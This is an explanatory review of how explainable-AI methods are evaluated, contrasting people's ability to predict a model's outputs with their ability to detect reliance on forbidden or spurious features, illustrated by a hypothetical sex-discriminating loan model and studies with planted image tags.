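# Do explanations help people detect unwanted model behaviour? Simulation accuracy and detection tests compared

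## What an overseer needs from an explanation, and two ways to test it

Explainable AI research develops methods for showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Their explanations range from coloured patches on an X-ray to a paragraph of prose, so researchers need a common way to compare them. Many use simulatability, which is how accurately a person, or a second model standing in for one, can predict the explained model's outputs after seeing explanations.

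An overseer must decide whether a model, or one of its outputs, is acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Some overseers check single outputs before they take effect. For example, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient. Other overseers look at many cases together and retrain or redesign the system.

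European law requires much the same. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, with obligations that apply from 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. None of these tasks requires an overseer to predict the system's next output. Learning what a model normally does may well make a person better at spotting anomalies, and much of the case for simulatability depends on that being true. It is also hard to certify that overseers can do these tasks. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance methods work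 for documentation or accuracy but do not easily cover effective human oversight.

### A loan model with a rule nobody wrote

A hypothetical bank uses a loan model that receives each applicant's income, debts, weekly working hours and sex, plus a code for the branch that took the application. The model approves everyone who earns more than $60,000 a year and rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000. Between those limits, it approves men and rejects women. The model learned this rule from old lending decisions; nobody at the bank wrote it. Of every 100 applicants, 40 earn more than $60,000, 40 earn less than $30,000, and 20 fall in between, half of them women.

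Feature reliance means that the model's output changes when an input feature changes. Changing the sex entry on the application of a woman who earns $45,000 turns her rejection into an approval, so the model relies on sex. The same change for a woman who earns $80,000 does not affect the decision. Only 20 applications in 100 would reveal the defect this way, so checking a handful at random could miss it.

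Sex is a sensitive attribute here, meaning a personal characteristic that the decision should not depend on. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits credit discrimination based on sex, race, religion and several other characteristics. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), Congress first passed it to remedy discrimination against women.

Suppose the bank deletes the sex entry and retrains the model. Most people in its records who work short hours are women, so the new model rejects middle earners with short hours and reproduces much of the old pattern. Working hours have become a proxy feature, meaning a permitted feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute and can stand in for it. But hours are also somewhat relevant to whether a person can repay, so an overseer who finds that the model relies on them still has to decide whether it should.

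A spurious feature is one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. If one bank branch happened to serve customers who repaid their loans, a model could learn to approve applications with that branch's code. It would do well on the old records but badly once the bank reassigned the codes. Spurious features are a problem because they will stop predicting well, whereas using a sensitive attribute is objectionable even when it predicts well.

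### What each format would show

The bank now wants to explain why it rejected the woman who earns $45,000. The explanation format, the form in which she or the overseer receives the explanation, greatly affects what they can find out.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Her scores might be −0.6 for sex, −0.3 for income and roughly zero for the rest. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes LIME, a widely used method that samples inputs near the one being explained and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs on them. For an image, the scores form a saliency map that marks the influential regions.

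A concept-based explanation scores ideas people already use, rather than raw entries. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of "chair" for a collection of pixels. For the loan, the display might read "financial security: low; steady employment: high". Sex appears only if whoever chose the concepts included it.

An explanation by similar training examples might show the overseer four earlier applicants whom the model treats as similar to this one, all women on middle incomes and all rejected. The display contains the evidence, but the overseer has to notice what the four have in common and then ask whether the model treats men on similar incomes differently.

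A counterfactual explanation shows a change to the input that would have changed the output. Two are true for this applicant: the model would have approved her if her income had been above $60,000, and also if her sex had been entered as "male". The method Hase and Bansal tested picks the altered version with the fewest edits and breaks ties by closeness to the original in the model's internal representation. Both versions here need one edit, so whether the overseer sees the one that reveals sex discrimination depends on a tie-break that isn't based on usefulness for oversight.

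A rule explanation states conditions under which the output almost always stays the same. For one woman, the rule could be "reject if income is under $60,000 and sex is female". For a woman with an income of $20,000, "reject if income is under $30,000" is enough, so the rule doesn't mention sex.

If a language model made the bank's decisions, it could also write a rationale such as "The applicant's income does not comfortably cover the repayments." This reads well but omits the one fact that an overseer needs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares such self-generated rationales with feature attributions written as sentences. The two can look alike, but only the attributions come from a calculation on the model.

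All of these displays concern one application. Doshi-Velez and Kim call that local interpretability, and they suggest that detecting bias may require global interpretability, which means knowing the patterns a model follows in general. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a loan officer who must know whether a model used gender this time, so learning that it rarely does is no help to her. An auditor of the whole model has a harder time with local explanations, since about eight in ten of them would truthfully leave sex out. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) makes the similar point that explanation tools typically clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases.

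### Predicting, catching errors, finding a forbidden feature

Studies of explanations often conflate three tasks whose correct answers are determined differently. When a participant predicts the model's output, the correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if it is wrong. When a participant looks for wrong outputs, the correct answer depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a loan applicant would have repaid. When a participant must say whether the model relied on a forbidden feature, researchers find the correct answer by changing that feature and checking whether the output changes. Nofshin and colleagues call this last task "forbidden features" and treat it separately from two kinds of prediction.

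Four applicants to the invented bank show how errors and forbidden reliance come apart.

| Applicant | Model's output | Would have repaid? | Wrong output? | Output depends on sex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, $80,000 | Approve | No | Yes | No |
| Woman, $45,000 | Reject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Woman, $45,000 | Reject | No | No | Yes |
| Woman, $20,000 | Reject | No | No | No |

An overseer who checks only for errors will accept the model's decision on the third applicant, who would indeed have defaulted, even though the model rejected them for an unlawful reason. Predicting what a model will do is also distinct from spotting its errors. The scoring in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), an experiment on bird identification, distinguishes the two, because a participant can name the bird correctly but fail to predict the model's mistake, or predict the mistake without knowing the bird.

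The gap that matters most for oversight is between predicting a model's outputs and detecting that it relies on a forbidden input. Someone who believes the loan model's text rationale will conclude that the bank requires an income of $60,000. That person will predict 90 of every 100 outputs correctly, missing only the ten men in the middle band, yet won't know that the model treats women differently. An auditor who knows this, but has only a rough idea of the income limits, could easily score lower.

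The best explanation may also depend on the task. Nofshin and colleagues gave feature attributions to 156 participants and found that the most faithful attributions worked best for spotting a forbidden feature. Attributions that stayed stable across similar cases worked better for predicting the effect of a changed input, most clearly among the stronger participants. The groups were small, with a median of ten people.

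### Faithful explanations and popular ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. A researcher can estimate it without recruiting participants. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on models that process language, urges researchers to distinguish faithfulness from the other qualities they want in an explanation. It is most often confused with plausibility. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, point out that comparing explanations with reasons collected from experts measures only whether the explanations are plausible. The bank's text rationale would pass that comparison, since a sensible loan officer does care about income.

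Faithfulness is nearly essential to an overseer, but it is not enough. A perfectly faithful attribution with forty rows may list the score for sex in row 31, where a tired reader misses it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports some researchers' view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model makes the predictions. The loan rationale is a problem for that view because it misstates the cause of the rejection and still supports 90% prediction accuracy.

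User satisfaction is an even poorer guide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. The advice came with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised. When the advice was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient lists. Yet 63% of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Hase and Bansal likewise found no sign that users' quality ratings predicted how much an explanation helped them.

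### How prediction came to stand for understanding

Interest in explanations grew faster than agreement on their purpose. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) found that researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models were diverse and occasionally conflicting. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation largely rested on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of testing to replace that standard.

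Application-grounded evaluation tests whether explanations improve results when real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores explanations or models on some formal quantity, such as how few features they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated that quantity.

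The simulation test belongs to the human-grounded level. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, participants see an input, its output and an explanation, and must say what to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal later had the experimenter edit the input and the participant predict what the model would do. This version is easier to run at scale and has become the usual one.

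Prediction tests caught on partly because they are easy to run. The experimenter doesn't need to plant a defect or recruit a panel of loan officers, because the model's own outputs supply the correct answers. The same test works for almost any model and any explanation format, so the scores look comparable. Application-grounded tests are slow and specific to one use, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers on language models rarely carry them out. Prediction also had official backing from DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose explainable AI programme defined simulatability as a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

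Besides the convenience of simulation tests, Hase and Bansal offer an argument for them: a person who can predict a model's outputs on new inputs shows an understanding of why it produces them. Arora and colleagues, more cautiously, call simulatability a "proxy" for understanding. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to make the predictions in place of a person and uses its score to approximate how useful explanations are to people.

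Doshi-Velez and Kim gave "better identification of errors, new facts, or less discrimination" as examples of success at the application-grounded level, which is close to what an overseer needs to achieve. They placed simulation one level down, as a simplified task, and listed among their open problems how to design simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one. They also asked that a study's claims match the type of evaluation it used.

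The food experiment gives a reason to take that open problem seriously. In a separate version, Buçinca and colleagues had 183 participants predict the AI's answers, and they scored 64% with both explanation formats. The formats looked equally good on this test, despite a 15-point difference in how people handled wrong advice. But handling wrong advice only required people to catch wrong outputs, not to discover that a model used something it should not. Researchers test for that with a detection task, in which people must say whether a model has a specific defect that the experimenter knows is present or absent. It is still an open question whether explanation formats that score well on prediction also help people detect such defects.

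## Measuring how well people can predict a model

Someone who knows a subject well can predict most of a fairly accurate model's outputs without understanding the model. If the model is right on 83% of cases, a participant who ignores the explanations and always gives the true answer will match 83% of its outputs. A simulation score therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases participants saw and what the experimenter compared their accuracy with.

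### Setting up the test

The experimenter first has to choose between forward and counterfactual simulation. In a counterfactual item for the loan example, participants might see that the model rejected the woman who earns $45,000, then predict its decision on an altered version of her application. If the altered entry is her sex, they are answering the auditor's question, but random edits will seldom produce such an item. The form has five entries, so changing one at random per item would alter the sex entry in a fifth of the items, and only a fifth of those would concern a middle earner. About one item in 25 would therefore expose the rule.

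Some experimenters still use the older version of the counterfactual test, in which participants change the input themselves. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a model's verdicts on wines or mushrooms, and to flip a verdict by adjusting one attribute. People did worse at flipping verdicts than at predicting them, which the researchers attributed to having to reason backwards from the desired verdict.

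People can often predict a model moderately well from examples alone, so a study of explanations also needs a baseline without them. Hase and Bansal tested the same participants before and after showing them explanations, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses the same two-phase design. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that participants in such a design see the same items twice, always in the same order, and may improve through practice. The objection seems right. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but in their forward test, seeing the learning examples a second time could have helped by itself. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much this helped. Colin and colleagues instead tested each participant in only one condition, which removes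 the practice effect but requires more people.

Forward tests also differ in whether participants can see explanations while they make their predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version allowed it, but with many explanation methods this makes the test trivial. A LIME display, for example, includes the predicted probability, so participants can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another, without explanations. Participants weren't allowed to look back at the explained examples, and some reported that they struggled to remember what they had learned.

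Later studies tried to reduce this memory load. Arora and colleagues inserted one test item after every two training items, and Colin and colleagues let participants consult the latest five training examples during each test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested people both with and without the explanation in view. Having to recall the explanation instead of reading it made predictions significantly less accurate for a decision tree, but not for a list of weights. Hiding explanations can thus penalise a format for being hard to memorise, which matters little to an overseer who will have the explanation on screen.

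In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept explanations visible without revealing the answer. Their simulated AI classified a jagged curve by whether it contained a particular peak or a particular valley. The explanation highlighted the feature's location without identifying it as the peak or the valley, so participants still had to inspect the curve. This works well when the experimenter invents the data but is hard to arrange with a real model.

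Researchers can choose test items so that participants can't predict a model well just by giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal's two main networks were right on 81% and 83% of cases, so they chose test items on which the networks were right only half the time. A participant who always gave the true answer would then score 50%, no better than chance. For the counterfactual test, they also made sure that half the edits changed the output.

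Even when a test has equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect answers, participants can predict some of the incorrect ones by making the same mistakes themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which uses language models in place of participants, reports scores above 70% on several balanced datasets when the simulator had seen only the task description and the class names. To score that high, the simulator must have matched at least 40% of the explained model's mistakes. Human participants may also share a model's mistakes, since an ambiguous sentence can mislead both. It is safer to choose a task at which participants have little skill. Arora and colleagues used a model that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do correctly only about 60% of the time.

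A careful study adds a group that receives an uninformative explanation, because people may try harder when they have something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues gave this group a map of the visually striking parts of each image, computed without using the model. This control also reveals a weakness of questionnaires. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal (2025)* compared useful explanations with placebo ones and with none, and concluded that all three might have seemed equally good if judged by user surveys alone. The useful explanations did lead to higher performance scores, although at least one comparison with the no-explanation group was not statistically significant.

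### Five methods and two clear gains

Hase and Bansal ran the first simulation study to combine a no-explanation baseline, balanced items and separate examples for explaining and testing. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten returned for a second test, and after exclusions the study had 2,166 predictions from 39 tests. Some tests used a network that labels excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The others used a network that predicts from tabular data about a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year.

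The five methods cover most of the formats in the loan example. LIME gave feature attributions, Anchor gave rules, Decision Boundary gave counterfactuals, Prototype gave similar cases, and Composite combined all four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw each original input with its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version. They then repeated the predictions with an explanation of the original output.

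The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had explanations. The text and tabular columns combine both tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
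| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME helped with tabular data and Prototype helped with counterfactual prediction. No other explanation produced a clear gain, including the display that combined everything. These two results need some caution, since twenty comparisons at the 5% level would yield about one significant result by chance. Prototype is also a separate model, so participants in that group were predicting a different network from everyone else.

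The null results are also uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals extend about ten points either side of the estimate, so a method could have helped considerably without the study detecting it, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge. Their study could confirm very few benefits, but it doesn't show that explanations are unhelpful.

In one of their failed items, the network had rated "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output became negative. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" leads to a positive rating, so it didn't apply to the edited version. LIME gave all three changed words tiny weights, which gave readers no reason to expect the output to flip. Only 7 of 13 participants got the item right.

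Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed "why the system thought what it did". On tabular data, Prototype had the lowest average rating of the five methods (4.2) and LIME the highest (5.4). Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the model's output on the edited version. A modest link could still exist, because moving from a rating of 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text, and the range for tabular data was almost identical.

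Baer and colleagues later found a similar gap between perceived and actual understanding in a study of 200 people. When the highlighted region covered only 55% of the part of the curve that mattered, participants predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Arora and colleagues tested explanations under conditions more likely to make them useful. Their 173 participants had 90 minutes, and during training they could rewrite hotel reviews and watch the model's output, confidence and highlighted words change as they typed. They still predicted the model's output no better with explanations than without, even when the model was a simple weighted sum of words and the explanation showed its actual weights.

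But Arora and colleagues also set a second task, in which participants edited a review to make the model less confident in its original output. One explanation made a large difference here, combining highlighted words with a list of the words most strongly associated with each class, both taken from a simple model trained to imitate the complex one. In test rounds, where the explanations were hidden, people who had trained with it cut the complex model's confidence by 24 points on average, compared with 9 points for people who had trained without explanations. They also reversed its output on 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for the other group. The two groups were about equally accurate at predicting the model's output, at 56% and 57% respectively.

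Arora and colleagues suggest that a person may learn a few of a model's associations without learning how it weighs them together. That is enough to manipulate the model but not to predict it. It might also be enough for an overseer looking for one forbidden feature, in which case a forward simulation test would not detect the knowledge the overseer needs.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 participants recruited online, to test whether saliency maps help people predict image classifiers. They chose three scenarios to represent different uses of explanations. The first, which they call bias detection, used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The second used a network that sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so that participants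 would have to learn the network's strategy. The third, about understanding failures, used two kinds of fox that a standard network often confused. That network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs, plus saliency maps if their group received them. They then predicted the outputs for seven new images without maps. The researchers left out the true labels, which Hase and Bansal had shown their participants, because the labels aren't needed for the task and could bias people. They balanced the husky and fox images so that the network was right half the time. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or a check question in any round. That left 723 people, or about 30 for each explanation in each scenario. Testing one method in one scenario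 cost about $50.

Their score, Utility-K, measures how much explanations improve accuracy after participants have studied K examples:

Utility-K = accuracy after K examples with explanations ÷ accuracy after the same K examples without explanations

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Take Grad-CAM, a method that draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network, in the husky scenario:

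| Examples studied | With Grad-CAM | Without explanations | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

Colin and colleagues combine the three values into one Utility score. They describe it as the area under the curve, but the published figure of 1.34 matches the plain average. The scores for all six methods and the uninformative control follow. Asterisks again mark a significant improvement over no explanation.

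| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The Utility ratios don't support the conclusion that explanations helped far more with huskies than with leaves, because the highest possible ratio depends on baseline accuracy. Participants in the leaf scenario already scored between 70% and 79% without explanations, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33. Grad-CAM's score for huskies is higher than that. Anyone who reports a ratio like this should include the baseline accuracy next to it.

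Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that no method is best everywhere. The basic Saliency method, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, tied for last among the real methods on huskies and for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the relevant feature matters. A pixel-by-pixel map breaks a large snowy background into specks, while Grad-CAM's map is too coarse to pick out fine leaf veins.

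No method helped with the foxes. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influence the network, but not what about those parts matters. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a participant still doesn't know what about the ears matters. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that methods tended to be less useful when the regions looked alike. Integrated Gradients didn't fit this pattern on leaves. It significantly improved predictions even though the regions it marked were as similar as any in the fox scenario.

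*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that aims to show what a network responds to, as well as where. It breaks the network's internal activity into visual concepts and shows where each one appears. On the same benchmark, the method significantly improved people's predictions in two of the three scenarios.

### What the husky score leaves out

In the husky scenario, participants only had to predict whether the network would output "husky" or "wolf". The network has a real defect that the explanations can reveal, but the researchers didn't score anyone on whether they could say that the network was using the background, or whether they thought this was a problem. The scenario also didn't include a sound network for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have raised false alarms.

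A high score is still some evidence that people noticed the background, because with balanced items it is hard to see how else a participant could predict 84% of the outputs. How strong this evidence is depends on how often accurate predictors know what rule they are following. After their prediction test, Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs. Only 12 of those 23 named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none.

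Some of the people who predicted well without naming the pattern may have understood it but lacked the words for it, since a bump in an abstract curve is harder to describe than snow. Of the 14 people who named the pattern, 12 also predicted well, but in this group prediction accuracy was a poor guide to who knew the pattern.

### Faithfulness scores and prediction scores

Researchers often rank saliency methods by faithfulness. A common measure, Deletion, removes the highlighted pixels step by step and records how quickly the network's score for its output falls. Colin and colleagues found that Deletion could not stand in for a study with people, because it did not predict Utility across their methods and scenarios. Some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. Two other faithfulness measures did not predict Utility any better.

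They also warn that a heavy focus on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. Six methods are weak evidence for this, and their maps also differed in how coarse and cluttered they looked. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by building explanations that looked alike and differed only in how much of the true region they covered.

| Share of highlighted area on the true region | Average prediction accuracy |
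|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Large differences in faithfulness affect prediction. People predicted clearly less accurately when faithfulness fell from 100% to 70%. Below 70%, their accuracy had little room to fall further, because chance is 50%. The study was too small to settle whether 85% faithfulness is worse than 100%. Colin and colleagues may have found no relationship because their methods differed too little in faithfulness, or because the Deletion metric measures it badly.

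In Baer and colleagues' study, many people performed near chance even with perfect explanations, so a good faithfulness score can't replace a test with users. Faithfulness still matters to an overseer, even if it is only weakly linked to prediction, because it helped people spot a forbidden feature in Nofshin and colleagues' experiment.

### When the explanation contains the answer

Hiding explanations at test time works for saliency maps, because people can learn a general pattern from them and apply it to new images. It works less well for written explanations, which are usually about one case. But showing written explanations during the test can cause label leakage, where the explanation gives away the output. If the bank's model writes "we cannot lend to this applicant because her income is too low", a participant who reads the sentence will predict a rejection without having learned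 anything about the model.

Banning explanations that leak the model's answer would not be sensible, because a good reason for a decision normally reveals the decision. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They propose a score, LAS, that accounts for leakage. To calculate it, a simulator, either a person or a language model, predicts each output three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.

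An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. The gain on each item is 1 if the simulator is right with both the input and the explanation, and 0 if not, minus the same quantity for the input alone. It can therefore be 1, 0 or −1. The score averages the gain within each group and then gives the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items)

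Suppose that the bank collects 100 written rationales, of which 80 leak.

| Rationales | Items | Right from application alone | Right with rationale added | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 90 | +0.18 |

In a plain simulation test, the rationales would raise accuracy by 18 points, from 72% to 90%. LAS is ½ × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.075, or 7.5 points. The score is lower because the rationales that didn't state the decision reduced the simulator's accuracy by 10 points, and LAS gives them the same weight as the larger leaking group.

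The adjustment can reverse the assessment of a method. Hase and colleagues tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One model wrote its explanations without reference to its own answer. A simulator with access to those explanations predicted 94% of the model's outputs, but the explanations had an LAS score of −15.8 points, compared with +4.3 for human explanations.

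Online raters who scored explanations for the same kinds of task gave higher ratings to those that revealed the answer (leakage). Their ratings did not track LAS. This may partly explain why ratings are a poor guide to what people learn from an explanation.

LAS also has problems, because its scores can change with the simulator and with the random starting point for training. Hase and colleagues mostly used a language model as the simulator. Retraining the models from different random starting points changed the score of −15.8 to −5.6 and −4.7, and using a different simulator changed the score for human explanations from +4.3 to −1.1. When three of the researchers acted as simulators for 600 items, their item-level scores correlated only moderately with the language model's (0.29).

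The formula also fails when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point this out in *RORA* and describe a more basic failure. For a set of yes-or-no questions, they compared relevant facts collected by people with sentences that only restated the question and its answer. LAS scored the restatements higher, at 0.131 compared with 0.024 for the facts. Their method, which identifies the words that leak the answer and trains the simulator to ignore them, ranked the facts higher.

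Hiding the class names does not solve the problem either. When *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* replaced them with labels such as "Class 0", a dummy explanation that stated the real class name beat every concept-based method. The paper recommends including a dummy like this in any such test, so that a method that scores no better than the dummy gets no credit for explaining the model.

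## Testing whether people notice a spurious feature in an image model

In a prediction test, the model's own outputs serve as the correct answers. A detection task also needs a model with a defect that the experimenter has confirmed. Image classifiers suit this well because an experimenter can add a spurious feature to the training photographs and then check that the trained network relies on it.

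### Wolves on snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, includes an early test of this kind. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

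They then showed ten photographs and the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

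That is a large change, but some of it may have little to do with LIME. The students were looking at the photographs for the second time, and the classifier's two errors already pointed to snow. 12 of the students had spotted the pattern from the outputs alone. Being asked the same questions again may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. The bigger problem is that nobody judged a sound classifier, so the fall from 10 to 3 could also mean that the explanations made students distrust any classifier.

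The counts also show that noticing a model's defect doesn't always stop people from trusting it. After the explanations, three students trusted the classifier but only two failed to mention snow, so at least one must have noticed the snow and trusted the classifier anyway.

### Building a model with a known defect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a more careful test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for grading knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. The question is whether she could discover this from post hoc explanations, which are computed for a model that has already been trained.

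They started by tying a spurious feature to a single class in each of three training datasets. The datasets were knee X-rays, photographs of ten dog breeds, and hand X-rays, which a network sorts into five stages of bone development. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. Other versions used a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

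A network trained on altered images may still ignore the addition, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the feature and that the network did not assign to the tied class, then added the feature and counted how many moved into that class:

Spurious score = P(output is the tied class after adding the feature | output was another class before)

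Suppose a network places 800 untagged hand X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 720 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 720 ÷ 800 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any of the three features, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. The normal networks are the sound models that the wolf study lacked.

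Researchers can also verify that a model relies on the background by removing the object from the image. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. When they removed the animals, the network still classified 97% of the empty backgrounds as if the animals were there.

The cut-offs restrict the test to extreme defects. The loan model from the first section discriminates unlawfully, but it would fall between the cut-offs and count as neither spurious nor normal. In this case, "female" is the added feature and rejection is the tied class. If half of the 40 high earners are men, the model approves 30 men, 20 of them high earners and 10 middle earners. Changing their sex entry to "female" would turn only the 10 middle earners into rejections, a score of 0.33. Results from networks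 whose predictions follow a tag more than 85% of the time probably overstate how easily people would find a defect that appears only in some cases.

### Checking the explanations before recruiting anyone

Adebayo and colleagues first tested whether the explanations contained anything a person could notice. For saliency maps, they compared pairs of maps with a standard index of visual similarity, on which unrelated images score close to 0. The researchers treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They calculated three measures.

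The known spurious signal detection measure compares the flawed network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, and a high value is good.

The cause-for-concern measure applies when an overseer doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at untagged images. It measures how similar the flawed network's maps of those images are to a sound network's. A high value is bad because the flawed network then looks normal.

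The false alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of tagged images. A high value is bad here too, because a sound network that ignores the tag then appears to rely on it.

These values are for hand X-rays and two of the four saliency methods tested. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive contributions as the calculation passes backwards through the network.

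| Measure | SmoothGrad, tag | SmoothGrad, blur | Guided Backpropagation, tag | Guided Backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Both methods highlight the tag fairly well when the network relies on it, but neither highlights the blur well. For the tag, Guided Backpropagation looks better than the other method in the top row but worse in the other two. The likely reason comes from the 2020 study, where Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the researchers replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random values. A method that produces similar maps for any network will highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

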